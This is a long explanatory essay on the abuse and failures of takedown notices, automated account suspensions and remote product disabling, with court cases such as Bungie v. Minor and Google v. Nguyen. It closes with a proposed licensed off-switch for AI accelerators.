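Complaints about single items can also get a whole account terminated. To keep its immunity, a service must have a policy of terminating the accounts of repeat infringers. On YouTube, a third copyright strike can end a channel. In 2019 YouTube sued Christopher Brady, accusing him of making false claims against three well-known Minecraft streamers. According to Engadget (2019), he demanded $150 to $300 through PayPal, or less in bitcoin, and threatened a third claim if they refused.

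One of the streamers sent a counter-notice, which required a name and address. A few days later, somebody made a fake emergency call that sent police to the streamer's home. YouTube suspected Brady but had no proof. EFF, a digital rights group, points out that such harassment discourages people from sending counter-notices, which are already fairly rare. A low number of counter-notices is therefore weak evidence that most removals were correct.

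### Counting false notices

*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) is the best-known study of the system. It drew on confidential interviews with copyright holders and online services, and on samples of real notices. It found "surprisingly high percentages of notices of questionable validity," with errors by both people and automated systems.

*The rise of the robo notice* (Karaganis and Urban, 2015) describes a close examination of about 1,800 takedown requests. This main sample came from the 108 million requests that Google Search received in six months of 2013. If the sample was representative, each percentage point of error corresponds to more than a million requests. But a questionable notice is not necessarily false. A researcher can see that a notice names one song and points to another, but often cannot tell whether the uploader had permission.

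Urban, Schofield and Karaganis (2017) found that errors in automated notices were mostly in identifying the works, while smaller copyright holders' notices more often rested on a weak legal claim. Better matching software would help with the first problem but not the second, since someone who misunderstands copyright law can identify the right video and still be wrong to have it removed.

The volume of takedown requests has grown greatly since 2013. Google's *Complaint* (2023), filed in the lawsuit described below, says the company receives requests covering more than 600 million web addresses a year. TorrentFreak's *Google Wins Lawsuit Against Scammers Who ‘Weaponized’ DMCA Takedowns* puts the total at more than 9 billion by the fall of 2024, presumably counting each address as a request. Checking 600 million addresses for one minute each would take 10 million hours a year, or more than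 5,000 full-time employees.

Totals of takedown requests include fraudulent requests as well as valid ones. Google warns complainants that it may send their notices to Lumen, a public database. Outsiders can search Lumen for suspicious patterns, such as one sender using many names, but it holds only the notices that companies choose to share. Neither the totals nor Lumen can establish how many notices are false, because that depends on facts about ownership and permission that the notices do not contain.

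Even an accurate error rate would be a poor measure of the harm. Google's lawsuit concerned about 117,000 web addresses, equal to 0.02 percent of a year's takedown volume, but more than 35,000 of them belonged to a single business.

### The T-shirt sellers

Google sued two men, Nguyen Van Duc and Pham Van Thien, in November 2023. According to its complaint, they used at least 65 Google accounts to make false copyright claims against 117,000 web addresses, mainly pages of online shops selling T-shirts. Google suspected them of false claims against more than half a million others. The men appeared to be connected with competing shops and wanted their rivals' pages removed from search results.

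The senders filed the notices in the names of Amazon, Elon Musk, Taylor Swift and several sports teams, among others. In one, they claimed that a T-shirt reading "Pharmacy Technician" infringed Musk's rights. They sometimes typed "TESTTT" or "this is funny game" in the box for a company name. Google says it uses people and software to review requests, but it removed many of the targeted pages. An account linked to Nguyen had posted a YouTube video explaining how to reach the top of Google's results in three minutes with fake complaints.

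The worst-hit business was a Google customer that spent tens of millions of dollars a year on search advertising. False notices targeted its pages from August to December 2022, and its traffic fell during the holiday shopping season. Google says the customer and its sellers lost more than $5 million in revenue, and Google lost between $2 million and $3 million, before it could restore all the pages. With that much money at stake, Google had a strong reason to investigate. It would have much less reason to help a small shop that buys no advertising. Such a shop also could not rely on the counter-notice deadline, because the duty to restore material covers what a host stores for its users, not links in search results.

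These are Google's allegations, and the defendants, apparently in Vietnam, never responded to them in court. In September 2024 the US District Court for the Northern District of California decided *Google LLC v. Nguyen et al* (2024) by default judgment, which a court can grant when the other side does not appear. The judgment permanently banned the two men from sending false notices or creating Google accounts. Google had asked for damages in its complaint but sought only the ban when it requested the default judgment. The ban may be hard to enforce against people abroad who are willing to use false names.

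### Impersonating Bungie

In March 2022, YouTube began removing videos about the game Destiny 2, including some on the channels of its developer, Bungie. Bungie lets fans post many kinds of videos about its games, but uses an outside company, CSC, to report those that break its rules. An impostor had sent false takedown notices from an email address resembling one of CSC's. Bungie claimed that YouTube would accept a notice from anyone with a Google account who said they represented a copyright holder, according to TorrentFreak's *Bungie Files Lawsuit to Punish Senders of Fake Destiny DMCA Notices*.

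The impostor was Nicholas Minor, a player who sent 96 false notices. YouTube had terminated his own channel earlier that month after genuine notices from CSC. According to the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting Summary Judgment* (2024), Minor said in his deposition that he had believed an earlier complaint against him was fraudulent and wanted to draw attention to the process.

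Google became suspicious on March 18, the day after the main wave began, and asked for proof of identity. Minor switched to another account. Checking one account at a time does little to stop someone who can open more, as Google also found with the 65 accounts in the T-shirt case.

Bungie had trouble telling YouTube that the notices were false. YouTube had a form for reporting infringement but no dedicated way for a copyright holder to report an impersonator. GameSpot reports that Bungie contacted two of its representatives at YouTube and Google on March 19 and received out-of-office replies. Google suspended the accounts on March 22 and began restoring videos and removing the strikes.

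Meanwhile, many players blamed Bungie. An impostor who sends false notices can also make people doubt the real ones. Minor had written to people whose videos had been removed and told them that CSC's real email address was the fraudulent one. He later tried to get his own videos back by claiming that the genuine notices against him were fake too.

Bungie first tried to identify the sender through a special DMCA subpoena, but copyright owners can use that kind only to identify alleged infringers. TorrentFreak (2022) reports that Google gave Bungie the account records in June. The records led to an internet connection in Rocklin, California, that someone had also used to send abusive emails to CSC and to play Destiny 2. Minor had also sent one of the fake notices against his own channel and then answered it with a counter-notice containing his real name and address.

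Minor admitted sending the notices, and in March 2024 the court granted Bungie's unopposed request for a ruling that he had violated the DMCA. He later agreed to an $8.1 million judgment and a worldwide ban on impersonating Bungie, according to TorrentFreak's *$8.1m Damages Agreed By YouTuber & Bungie For 96 Bogus DMCA Notices* (2024). The sum was $150,000 for each of 54 copyrighted works. It is a poor guide to other cases because the two sides agreed on it and no court calculated Bungie's losses. For false notices, the law lists only actual damages, costs and legal fees.

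Minor owed millions, although he targeted far fewer items than the T-shirt sellers, who owed nothing. He lived in California and had left enough records for Bungie to find him, so the penalty may have deterred people like him but not people who operate anonymously from abroad.

### Why few senders pay

A notice can be false even when its sender is not an impostor. The leading case on subsection 512(f), *Lenz v. Universal*, began with a home video of a toddler dancing to a Prince song. Universal had YouTube remove it, and the child's mother, Stephanie Lenz, sued. She argued that the video was fair use, which permits some unauthorized uses of copyrighted work, such as criticism or teaching.

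The federal appeals court ruled that a copyright holder must consider fair use before sending a notice. But the sender is liable only if it lacked a "subjective, good faith belief" that the material was infringing, as the court in Minor's case summarized the rule. A sincere belief protects the sender even if it is unreasonable, so a careless sender can escape liability. Before filing a lawsuit, the victim usually has no access to evidence of what the sender believed, such as internal emails.

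The victim must also show that the host relied on the false statement and that this caused damage. An amateur whose video is taken down for two weeks may have lost little that a court can measure in money, and a lawyer could cost much more. *Lenz* leaves people harmed by honest mistakes without compensation, though the rule makes some sense for copyright holders, because fair use is often uncertain and a stricter rule could punish those mistakes.

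*Plaintiffs Make Some Progress in 512(f) Cases*, a legal blog post, calls the requirement to prove the sender's knowledge "typically insurmountable" and attributes Bungie's easy win partly to Minor's admissions. Several other successful plaintiffs faced no opposition. The *Second Report and Recommendation for Damages, Fees, and Costs*, from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, followed the same judge's recommendation of a default judgment against a man whose false notices disabled a company's accounts on Facebook, Instagram and Amazon. These cases show that a court will act against obvious fraud, but they reveal little about how it would treat a defendant who appears in court and claims to have made a mistake.

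### Intimate images and the 48-hour rule

Copyright law is a poor tool for removing intimate pictures because the photographer usually owns the copyright. The US Copyright Office explains that someone who appears in a photograph but did not take it generally cannot send a DMCA notice.

The Take It Down Act covers intimate images published without the subject's consent, including realistic fakes made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove a reported image within 48 hours, and the law provides no counter-notice process.

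The fixed deadline is easier to justify for intimate images than for most copyright disputes, because people can copy the images quickly and money can't undo the harm. A counter-notice system like the one in section 512 would also let an abuser get an image restored unless the victim sued within about two weeks.

But the opportunity for abuse is also greater. A moderator can easily see whether an image is intimate, but not whether the person in it agreed to its publication. A platform that is unsure has an incentive to remove the image, as a host does under section 512. If a false report gets a performer's lawful pictures removed, the platform has no deadline for restoring them, and the performer must rely on whatever appeal the platform chooses to offer. A quick review after removal could correct such mistakes while keeping genuine victims' images offline during the review.

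### The case for fast removal

Copyright holders can reply that false notices are a small problem compared with infringement. The volume of complaints makes individual checks impractical, but it also suggests how much copying copyright holders have to deal with. TorrentFreak, which often reports on abuse, notes that most notices are legitimate. A removed copy may also reappear at another address, so the owner has to start again.

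Delay can make a correct removal nearly worthless. If a pirated stream of a football match stays up for two hours, the audience has already seen the match. A new film may earn much of its money in its first few weeks. Requiring a court order, or even a careful review of every notice, would favor large companies with legal departments over independent musicians and photographers.

Some services give selected copyright holders faster tools than the law requires. YouTube's Content ID automatically compares uploads with copyrighted works and can block a match before anyone sees it. In a lawsuit by smaller copyright holders who wanted access, YouTube (2022) argued that the tool was too powerful to give to everyone. It accused one former plaintiff, Pirate Monitor, of widely abusing ordinary takedown notices, including by uploading hundreds of the targeted videos itself. Restricting access makes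 fraud harder, but a musician without access has to search for copies by hand.

A host can check senders' identities in advance, which reduces impersonation without slowing every removal. If YouTube had confirmed new addresses with a known contact at Bungie, it could have rejected Minor's notices, and CSC's genuine ones would have gone through as usual after the first check. Google could have done the same with notices sent in Amazon's name. But the T-shirt sellers also invented companies, and calling an invented company's contact would not reveal that the company was fake.

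Google could have looked instead at how the accounts behaved. A new account that reports thousands of pages belonging to one shop deserves a closer look, especially if it claims to represent a famous company. Google could remove the first few pages immediately and hold the rest for a person to check. This limit would sometimes delay an honest copyright owner who has just found a large pirate site, so a sender with a verified identity and a good record should be able to exceed it.

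## Abuse reports and automated account suspensions

Section 512 gives people accused of copyright infringement a formal way to reply and a rough date for getting their material back. Reports of phishing, hacking or spam usually have no such procedure. The host or registrar that receives one applies its own terms of service, often through software, and may cut off a customer before anyone reads the customer's reply. Large platforms also scan accounts for abuse themselves, so they can suspend an account without receiving a complaint.

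### One page on itch.io

Itch.io, an online marketplace for independent video games, went offline for several hours in December 2024 because of a complaint about a single page. Aftermath reports that its founder, Leaf Corcoran, said the page was someone's fan page for a game based on Funko's toy figures, with screenshots and links to the official site.

Funko used a company called BrandShield to look for misuse of its brand. According to Know Your Meme, BrandShield reported the page to Linode, which hosted itch.io's servers, and to iwantmyname, the site's domain registrar. Itch.io removed the page as soon as it received the notice and told the registrar that it had done so. Corcoran thinks that nobody read this reply and that the registrar's automated system then disabled the domain. The servers kept running, but the domain now pointed to addresses that did not belong to itch.io, Game World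 Observer reports. Visitors could still reach the site by typing its IP address, which few people would know.

Funko and BrandShield blamed the registrar, while Corcoran blamed BrandShield, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Funko and BrandShield say it wasn’t their fault itch.io was taken offline*. Funko said that BrandShield had asked only for the page to be removed. But Techdirt's *IP Slapstick* points out that this does not explain why the request cited "fraud and phishing." A phishing report is more urgent than a brand dispute, which can wait a few days, because the page may already be stealing passwords.

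A registrar also controls only the address of the whole site and cannot remove a single page, so its only available response was far too broad for the complaint. If Corcoran is right about the automated system, nobody decided that a fan page justified closing the entire marketplace. The registrar could have avoided the outage by checking whether the page was still there.

### Forged evidence against Tor relays

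BrandShield's report concerned a page that existed, but in late October 2024, hosting companies began receiving complaints that wrongly attributed attacks to Tor relays. Tor is a network that hides its users' locations by passing their traffic through several of these relays, which are servers, many of them run by volunteers.

Every packet of data on the internet carries a sender's address, but the sending computer fills it in and can use a false one. According to CyberInsider, Tor co-founder Roger Dingledine's leading theory was that attackers had sent connection requests to many unrelated machines and given Tor relays as the sender. The relays seemed to the receiving machines to be scanning for weaknesses, and automated systems then sent abuse complaints to the relays' hosts. Network operators can block outgoing packets that carry somebody else's address, but Active Countermeasures' *TOR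 Network DOS Attack* notes that not all of them do.

When a request carries a forged source address, the replies go to the address's real owner. Some relay operators noticed small numbers of replies to requests they had never sent, which was a sign of forgery. A host could also have asked whether the complainant had recorded a full two-way exchange, which is much harder to fake than an opening request. But some of those involved refused to investigate, which the Tor Project said had amplified the attack, according to Cybersecurity Help's *IP spoofing attack targets Tor network, triggers relay shutdowns*.

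Evidence counts against someone only to the extent that it would be hard to produce if they were innocent. Anyone can put a false address on a packet, edit a screenshot or type another company's name into a complaint form. Receiving many complaints does not solve the problem, because one forger can provoke all of them. The people complaining may even be sincere, as many who reported the Tor relays probably were.

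Investigators traced the forged traffic and had its source shut down on November 7, according to *Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024), a statement on the Tor Project's forum. The Tor Project's *Arti, Rdsys, Tor network health* (2024) describes only a few relays going offline temporarily and a lot of needless work for their operators, though OCCRP reports that the attackers boasted of bringing Tor to a partial halt. Tor's relays are spread across many hosts, so no single host could have caused an outage like itch.io's.

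### A father's medical photographs

Suspensions can also start with automated scanning instead of a report from a person. In February 2021, a San Francisco father identified only as Mark photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a medical appointment. The photos went to Google's cloud, where software flagged them as possible child sexual abuse material. Google disabled his account and reported him to the authorities.

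Mark lost his email, contacts, pictures of his son's first years and phone plan, according to The Independent. He learned of the police investigation from a letter that arrived in December 2021, according to Techdirt's *Horrifying*. The police cleared him, and police in Houston cleared another father in a similar case. Google still refused to restore Mark's account after he sent proof that the police had cleared him, EFF reports.

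PetaPixel's *Google Flags Photos of Father’s Sick Son as Child Abuse, Informs Police* (2022) says that a human moderator would have reviewed the photos before Google took action. The software had correctly recognized what the photos showed but could not determine why the father had taken them. A reviewer who sees only the same photos may well also mistake them for abuse. The appeal was a better opportunity to correct the mistake, because by then Google had information that the software and the first reviewer had lacked.

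### Why most flags can be wrong

When abuse is rare, even a very accurate detector can flag mostly innocent accounts. Suppose a platform has a billion accounts, of which 10,000 are abusive, and its detector flags 99 percent of the abusive accounts and 0.1 percent of the innocent ones. It will correctly flag 9,900 accounts and wrongly flag about one million, so only about 1 percent of its flags will be right.

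In general, if *p* is the share of accounts that are abusive, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). Here *p* is one in 100,000. Raising the detection rate to 100 percent would hardly change the result, because innocent accounts so outnumber abusive ones that almost all the errors are false alarms.

The platform can do better by narrowing the search first. Suppose it runs the detector only on a million accounts that users have reported or that show another warning sign, and that these include 9,000 of the 10,000 abusive accounts. The platform can also have people check each flag. Suppose they confirm 95 percent of the correct flags and reject 95 percent of the wrong ones.

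| Procedure | Abusive accounts suspended | Innocent accounts suspended | Suspensions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 9,900 | 999,990 | 1% |
| Detector, then human review | 9,405 | 50,000 | 16% |
| Filter, then detector | 8,910 | 991 | 90% |
| Filter, detector, then human review | 8,465 | 50 | 99% |

Human review alone removes most of the wrongful suspensions but still leaves about five for every correct one. At five minutes a flag, checking a million flags takes about 84,000 hours, compared with about 825 hours if the platform filters them first. But filtering makes the platform miss more abusers, about 1,535 under the full procedure compared with 100 for the detector alone.

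These figures are based on the assumption that each step makes its mistakes independently, which is too optimistic. A filter selects accounts that look suspicious, and the detector is more likely to wrongly flag innocent accounts that look suspicious. If the detector's false-alarm rate in the filtered group were 1 percent instead of 0.1 percent, only 47 percent of flags would be correct before human review. Mark's case suggests that reviewers can make the same mistakes as the detector.

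### Suspensions at Meta

Meta has admitted to several wrongful suspensions. In June 2025 it removed the Facebook page of the German edition of *Playboy* for supposed fraud, then said this had been a mistake. It later removed the page again, alleging sexual solicitation, according to stol.it's *Facebook-Seite des deutschen Playboy gesperrt*. The publisher said Meta had never identified the offending content.

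Ten local chapters of the German Greens' youth wing lost access to their Instagram accounts, according to *Moderation gone wild*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org. Meta accused the Bonn chapter of impersonating a business. The chapter's members moved to a regional account. Meta closed that account in February 2025 and rejected both appeals with the same stock text. Several local Greenpeace groups faced similar accusations. Some of their accounts stayed closed even after lawyers sent Meta documents from the national organization confirming that the groups were genuine.

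More accusations of harming children followed in 2026. In July Meta permanently disabled the Instagram account of Jack Rastorfer, a 19-year-old sports photographer in Kansas who got most of his work through the platform. PetaPixel's *Sports Photographer Has Instagram Account Wrongfully Banned by Meta* (2026) reports that Meta said he had broken its rules on the sexualization of children and rejected his appeal. Meta acknowledged the error and restored the account after a television station reached a person at the company. WMAR-2 News' *Locked out of Instagram or Facebook?* reports that two women in Maryland faced a similar accusation and regained their accounts after a local station contacted Meta.

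Suspending one account can also disable others. *Metas Willkür unterworfen*, a later netzpolitik.org article, describes a journalist in Berlin who lost the Instagram accounts of a podcast and an equipment rental service because Meta had removed the Facebook account linked to them.

None of this shows how often Meta is wrong, because journalists hear mainly from people who believe they are innocent. Meta's enforcement reports do show that a technical fault temporarily caused a sharp rise in false results in the last quarter of 2025, according to elbalad.news' *بعد إصلاح العطل يبدأ الكابوس.. فيسبوك يحظر آلاف الحسابات*. Meta's Oversight Board, an independent panel that Meta funds, reviewed a permanent account ban for the first time in 2026 and upheld the ban because the user had made severe threats of violence. But Bell (2026), in *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts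 are baffling*, reports that the board had "due process concerns" about how Meta handles such bans.

### Google Cloud suspends Railway

A suspension does more damage when the customer has customers of its own. Railway runs other companies' applications on its own machines and on servers it rents from Google Cloud and AWS. On May 19, 2026, Google Cloud automatically suspended Railway's account, along with many others, without warning. Railway told The Stack that it spends about $2 million a month with Google Cloud.

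*Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026), Railway's write-up of the outage, says that Google restored access to the company's account within about 20 minutes, but the outage lasted about eight hours. Restoring access did not restart the servers or reconnect their disks and networks, which each had to recover separately. The code-hosting service GitHub then limited Railway's requests because so many arrived at once, and this blocked some logins and new software builds.

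Applications on Railway's own machines and on AWS were still running, but visitors soon could not reach them either. The proxies that directed visitors to the right machine got their routes from a control plane on Google Cloud. They kept working from saved copies of the routes, but these began to expire at 22:35 UTC, about 25 minutes after the first sign of trouble. Eventually every application on Railway was unreachable. As in Facebook's 2021 outage, a harmful program could have kept running while its owner had no remote way to stop it. Railway took responsibility for the proxies' dependence on Google Cloud and said it would remove it.

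Google had not publicly explained the suspension when InfoQ (2026) covered it. In its report, Railway says only that Google had acted "incorrectly." TechRadar reports that Railway complained Google took nearly an hour to engage with it, which seems inconsistent with the account's quick return.

Google repeatedly suspended the access of a smaller Google Cloud customer, the certificate company SSLMate. In one case, SSLMate's appeal went unanswered over a weekend and Google then extended the suspension, according to the company operator's blog, agwa.name. Google restored access on Monday, after the operator's post about the suspension had reached the front page of Hacker News, a technology forum. One SSLMate customer's connection kept working through every suspension, even though it belonged to the same suspended project as the others.

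### Reasons and appeals in the European Union

SSLMate, Rastorfer and the women in Maryland all got their accounts back after publicity, which not everyone can get. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a company that suspends an account to provide a "clear and specific" explanation, and it allows the user to appeal to the platform and then to an independent dispute body.

Platforms often explain suspensions poorly, and a user who does not know the accusation can do little more than deny it. Meta says its notices comply with the law, but many users complain that it never tells them which rule they broke. Germany's regulator received more than 2,000 complaints under the act in 2025, most often about restrictions without a proper explanation, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ваш акаунт в Instagram можуть заблокувати без пояснень*.

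Internal appeals have had more visible results. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30 percent of the 165 million decisions users appealed. That rate may not apply to all moderation decisions, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case. The total includes removed posts and reduced visibility as well as suspensions. Still, nearly 50 million reversals show that mistakes are common enough for appeals to be worthwhile.

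European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026) notes that platforms may not decide these appeals solely by automated means. Meta told taz that it checks appeals automatically (*Zensur auf Meta-Plattformen*), which leaves unclear how often a person also reviews them. Until now, according to the Commission's preliminary findings, users could not explain their appeals to Meta or attach evidence. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* reports that on November 30, 2026, the Commission made binding Meta's promise to add a text box and let users attach up to three files. Meta has four months to comply. The Greenpeace groups' experience suggests that being able to send documents is not enough. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, also doubts that these changes will fix wrongful suspensions.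 Martha Dimitratou, whose organization tracks online censorship, wants Meta to commit to deadlines for lifting such suspensions.

### Outside dispute settlement

If an internal appeal fails, a user can take the case to a certified dispute body. The platform normally pays, but the body's decision is not binding. Appeals Centre Europe, one such body, made more than 10,200 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, of which about 88 percent favored the user, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). But in 72 percent of all cases, the user won by default because the platform had not supplied the disputed content. When the body could examine the content, it disagreed with the platform 59 percent of the time.

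The process worked worst for suspended accounts. Of more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions, the body could review fewer than 150, and it overturned 35 percent of those. Meta supplied content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases. Decisions of all types took an average of 65 days, and a wait that long could ruin a business that depends on its account. The body also does not accept disputes about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material, so it may be unable to help people facing the most damaging accusation.

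A user can win a dispute and still remain locked out. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports results from another dispute settlement body, User Rights, where some of them work. The eventual outcome matched User Rights' recommendation in nearly 90 percent of cases involving TikTok but only about 13 percent of those involving Meta's platforms.

Platforms also have complaints about the system. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) argues that free appeals at the platforms' expense reward quantity over quality. The article presents the perspective of an industry partnership of online platforms that runs a working group on the subject, but its point about incentives is reasonable. In the experiment that influenced the law, users paid a fee and got it back if they won, which discouraged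 weak cases. Dispute bodies now compete for users, so none charges a fee. A small refundable fee might reduce the caseload, but it would not make platforms supply the missing content.

The act also requires platforms to stop processing reports, after a warning, from anyone who frequently sends plainly unfounded ones. This could restrain a false reporter who keeps using the same identity. It would have done little in the itch.io case, where a single report was enough, and nothing against the Tor attackers, who got other people to complain for them. This rule and the rights to an internal appeal and outside dispute settlement apply to online platforms, which publish their users' material, but generally not to registrars or cloud hosts. A business like Railway therefore generally cannot use those rights against its cloud provider.

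### The case for acting first

Platforms have a serious reason to suspend accounts before hearing from their owners. A spam account that sends 100 messages a minute would send 144,000 during a 24-hour warning period. Someone sharing images of child abuse could use that time to delete evidence or move to another account. Explaining a suspension in detail can also help spammers learn what triggers detection. Meta told netzpolitik.org that it suspends accounts only for persistent violations or grave risks, such as child abuse material and calls for violence.

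Platforms also leave up a lot of material they should remove. Among the decisions it reviewed, Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with 63 percent of those to leave reported content up and 52 percent of those to remove it. Campaign groups chose many of the reported posts, so the first figure probably overstates the general error rate, but judging moderation only by wrongful suspensions would miss these errors.

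The need for speed is a good reason not to require advance warning in every case, but a much weaker reason to refuse to hear appeals, because the account stays suspended while the platform considers them. It also doesn't justify cutting off everything at once. Google could have blocked Mark from sharing the photographs while leaving him his email and phone service. In a case like Railway's, a host can first isolate any server that seems to be causing harm, then phone the customer before shutting down the rest. The call would take a few minutes, and Railway already had an account manager at Google.

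## Remote disabling of products by their makers

Google suspended Railway's access to servers that Google owned. Manufacturers and dealers can also disable products they have already sold, because many cars, meters and appliances stay connected to the company. The connection usually has an everyday purpose, such as delivering updates or collecting payments. It can also serve as a central shutdown mechanism, and the buyer may learn of this only when the product stops working.

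### Smart meters and unpaid bills

A smart meter measures a home's electricity use and reports it to the supplier over a network. Many models also contain a switch that lets the supplier disconnect the home remotely. Anderson and Fuloria, in *Who controls the off switch?* (2010), warned that these switches would give an attacker a way to cut off power to a whole country.

Suppliers wanted the switch mainly to deal with unpaid bills. In Europe they generally could not cut off customers in debt, but they could move them to prepayment meters. Installing one could require a court order and a visit to the home, where staff sometimes faced threats. With a smart meter, the supplier could make the change by sending a message. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Who controls the off switch?* (2010), the blog post announcing the paper, says Britain planned to replace 47 million meters. In Italy, the utility ENEL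 had already installed more than 30 million smart meters, and the easier move to prepayment had saved it a lot of money.

Before smart meters, anyone who wanted to black out a country had to attack power stations, transmission lines or substations. In Anderson and Fuloria's worst case, an attacker takes over the central system that sends commands to the meters and orders them all to cut off power. The attacker then changes the cryptographic keys by which the meters recognize genuine commands, so the supplier cannot restore power remotely and electricians have to visit each home. If 10,000 electricians each restored 20 homes a day, reaching 20 million homes would take 100 days. Anderson and Fuloria expected deaths from cold, from failed medical equipment and from amateur attempts to bypass the meters. A faulty software update could cause a similar blackout.

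### Delays, shared control and backup keys

Anderson and Fuloria proposed that a meter warn the household and wait about 14 days before switching to prepayment, so that a mass attack would become obvious before anyone lost power. Prepayment meters commonly hold a reserve of about 20 kilowatt-hours, which a customer can release by pressing a button. Anderson and Fuloria rejected a general emergency "on" switch because people could use it to avoid paying.

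A 14-day delay is too long for commands meant to reduce demand during a power shortage. Anderson and Fuloria suggested instead raising the price for two hours, say from 15 to 150 pence per kilowatt-hour, and letting households decide whether to switch to batteries. Suppliers would then not need a compulsory disconnection command. But they also noted that an attacker could set a price so high that prepaying customers quickly run out of credit, so the meter would need a limit on prices as well.

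Recovery from an attack was harder to plan. Each meter could hold the public keys of all six large British suppliers. If an attacker stole one supplier's signing key, that supplier's customers could register with another supplier, which would turn their meters back on. But a thief with any one of the six keys could then take over every meter. Anderson and Fuloria therefore considered requiring two companies, or one company and the regulator, to approve a takeover. The regulator's equipment could also limit takeovers to a few thousand a day.

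That limit would also slow the rescue. The hacked supplier in their example has four million customers, and moving them all at 5,000 a day would take 800 days unless somebody could raise the limit.

They also suggested keeping a backup key offline in a vault, as Microsoft does for Windows updates. The backup would help if the ordinary key were stolen, but they doubted it would be enough against an attacker who had taken a job at the company.

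Britain went ahead with the switch, and suppliers' commands now pass through a central communications company that looks for unusual volumes. Authorized use of the switch also caused harm when suppliers remotely moved customers in debt to prepayment and some who could not afford to add credit went without power. In 2023 the energy regulator, Ofgem, had suppliers suspend involuntary moves, and it later banned such moves for some of the most vulnerable households. The Netherlands, by contrast, dropped the remote switch from its later meters.

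### Books, cars and a home hub

In 2009, Amazon remotely deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm* from customers' Kindle e-readers after learning that the publisher selling them in its store did not hold the US rights. It refunded the price. A bookshop with the same problem could not have taken printed copies back from people's homes. A student whose notes on *1984* were useless without the text sued. Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, apologized, and the company offered to restore the books. In a settlement, it promised to limit such deletions.

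A car dealer in Austin, Texas, fitted the cars it sold with a device that let it remotely sound the horn or keep the engine from starting if a buyer missed payments. In 2010, more than 100 of the cars would not start or honked uncontrollably. Police accused a dismissed employee of using a former colleague's login to go through the customer list and trigger the devices.

The device could not stop a car that was already running, which kept the attack from being much more dangerous. Owners called tow trucks or missed work, and some disconnected their batteries to silence the horns. They could not cancel the command themselves, and the trouble ended only when the dealer changed its staff's passwords. A cap on bulk actions would have suited this system, because a dealer rarely needs to immobilize 100 cars in a few days.

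In 2016 Nest, a home-automation company under the same parent as Google, disabled the Revolv hub for business reasons. The hub let people control lights, locks and other devices from one app. Nest had bought the hub's maker and moved the staff to other work. The hubs depended on an online service, so Nest could disable them by shutting it down, without sending a stop command. Nest offered refunds after customers complained.

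### Trains, inverters and buses

In Poland, several regional trains made by Newag would not start after an independent workshop had serviced them. The workshop hired security researchers, who reported finding code that locked a train under certain conditions, such as when it had stood in one place for a long time or was at a competitor's workshop. The researchers also worked out how to get the trains running again. Such a lock could push railways to buy maintenance from the manufacturer. Newag denies that it installed any locks and says others could have altered the software.

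Newag sued the workshop and the researchers for copyright infringement and unfair competition. A ruling on those claims would not necessarily settle who wrote the locks. If the researchers are right about how the locks worked, the train checked the conditions itself, so nobody had to send a command. An operator that watches only for suspicious messages from outside would miss this kind of stop.

In November 2024, some solar inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States. Inverters convert the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that homes use. The devices displayed a message saying that they could not be used in that country and telling owners to contact their supplier, which was little help to anyone who had bought from an unauthorized importer. Sol-Ark, which had the exclusive right to sell Deye's inverters in the US, denied disabling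 them. Deye described the block as a check on whether a device was authorized for the market.

In 2025 Ruter, the public transport company for the Oslo area, investigated whether manufacturers could remotely disable their buses. It tested one bus from the Chinese company Yutong and one from the Dutch company VDL underground to isolate them from outside signals. It found that Yutong could access its bus's software, including the system that controls the battery and power supply, over a mobile connection for updates and diagnostics. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable.

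The tests showed that Yutong had remote access to its buses, but Ruter did not show Yutong stopping one and found that nobody could steer one remotely. The VDL bus could not receive remote updates, so VDL could not use them to stop the bus or fix a software fault. Ruter planned to require stronger security in future purchases, which a large buyer can do much more easily than someone who buys one car or one inverter.

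### An off switch inside an AI chip

Makers gained the ability to disable these products through payments, updates or sales restrictions. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building an off-switch into AI accelerators, the chips that perform most of the calculations for AI systems. Petrie wants to prevent people from using stolen or smuggled chips, and to let an authority restrict AI development if the risks change quickly.

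The new owner of a smuggled chip could block an ordinary "off" message by disconnecting the chip from the internet. Petrie's chip would instead stop working unless it kept receiving permission. He would place thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, throughout the chip, each controlling an essential operation.

Each block generates a random number and sends it to the authority, probably through the chip's owner. The authority signs a license for that number with its private key. The block checks the signature against a public key built into the circuit and, if it is valid, adds a set amount to its usage allowance. Every operation uses up some of the allowance, and at zero the block stops working. Because the random number changes each time, nobody can reuse an old license.

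To run the chip without permission, someone would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the surrounding circuits. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up only about 0.5 percent of a chip such as Nvidia's H100. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI rules, calls hardware off-switches largely theoretical. The design would do nothing about chips already in use, and new chips take years to develop and manufacture and even longer to replace older ones.

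### What could wrongly halt the chips

The thousands of blocks protect against a chip failing to stop, but they all depend on the same source of licenses. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the authority's keys, all the chips would eventually halt permanently. Petrie recommends storing encrypted backups in several places, though each backup is another copy a thief could steal.

A stolen key would let the thief issue unlimited licenses, so the off switch would no longer work. The thief could not use the key to halt chips, because the design has no halt command. But since the matching public key is part of the circuit, nobody could replace it in chips already sold. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches, so that one stolen key affects fewer chips, and requiring several parties to cooperate to use a key.

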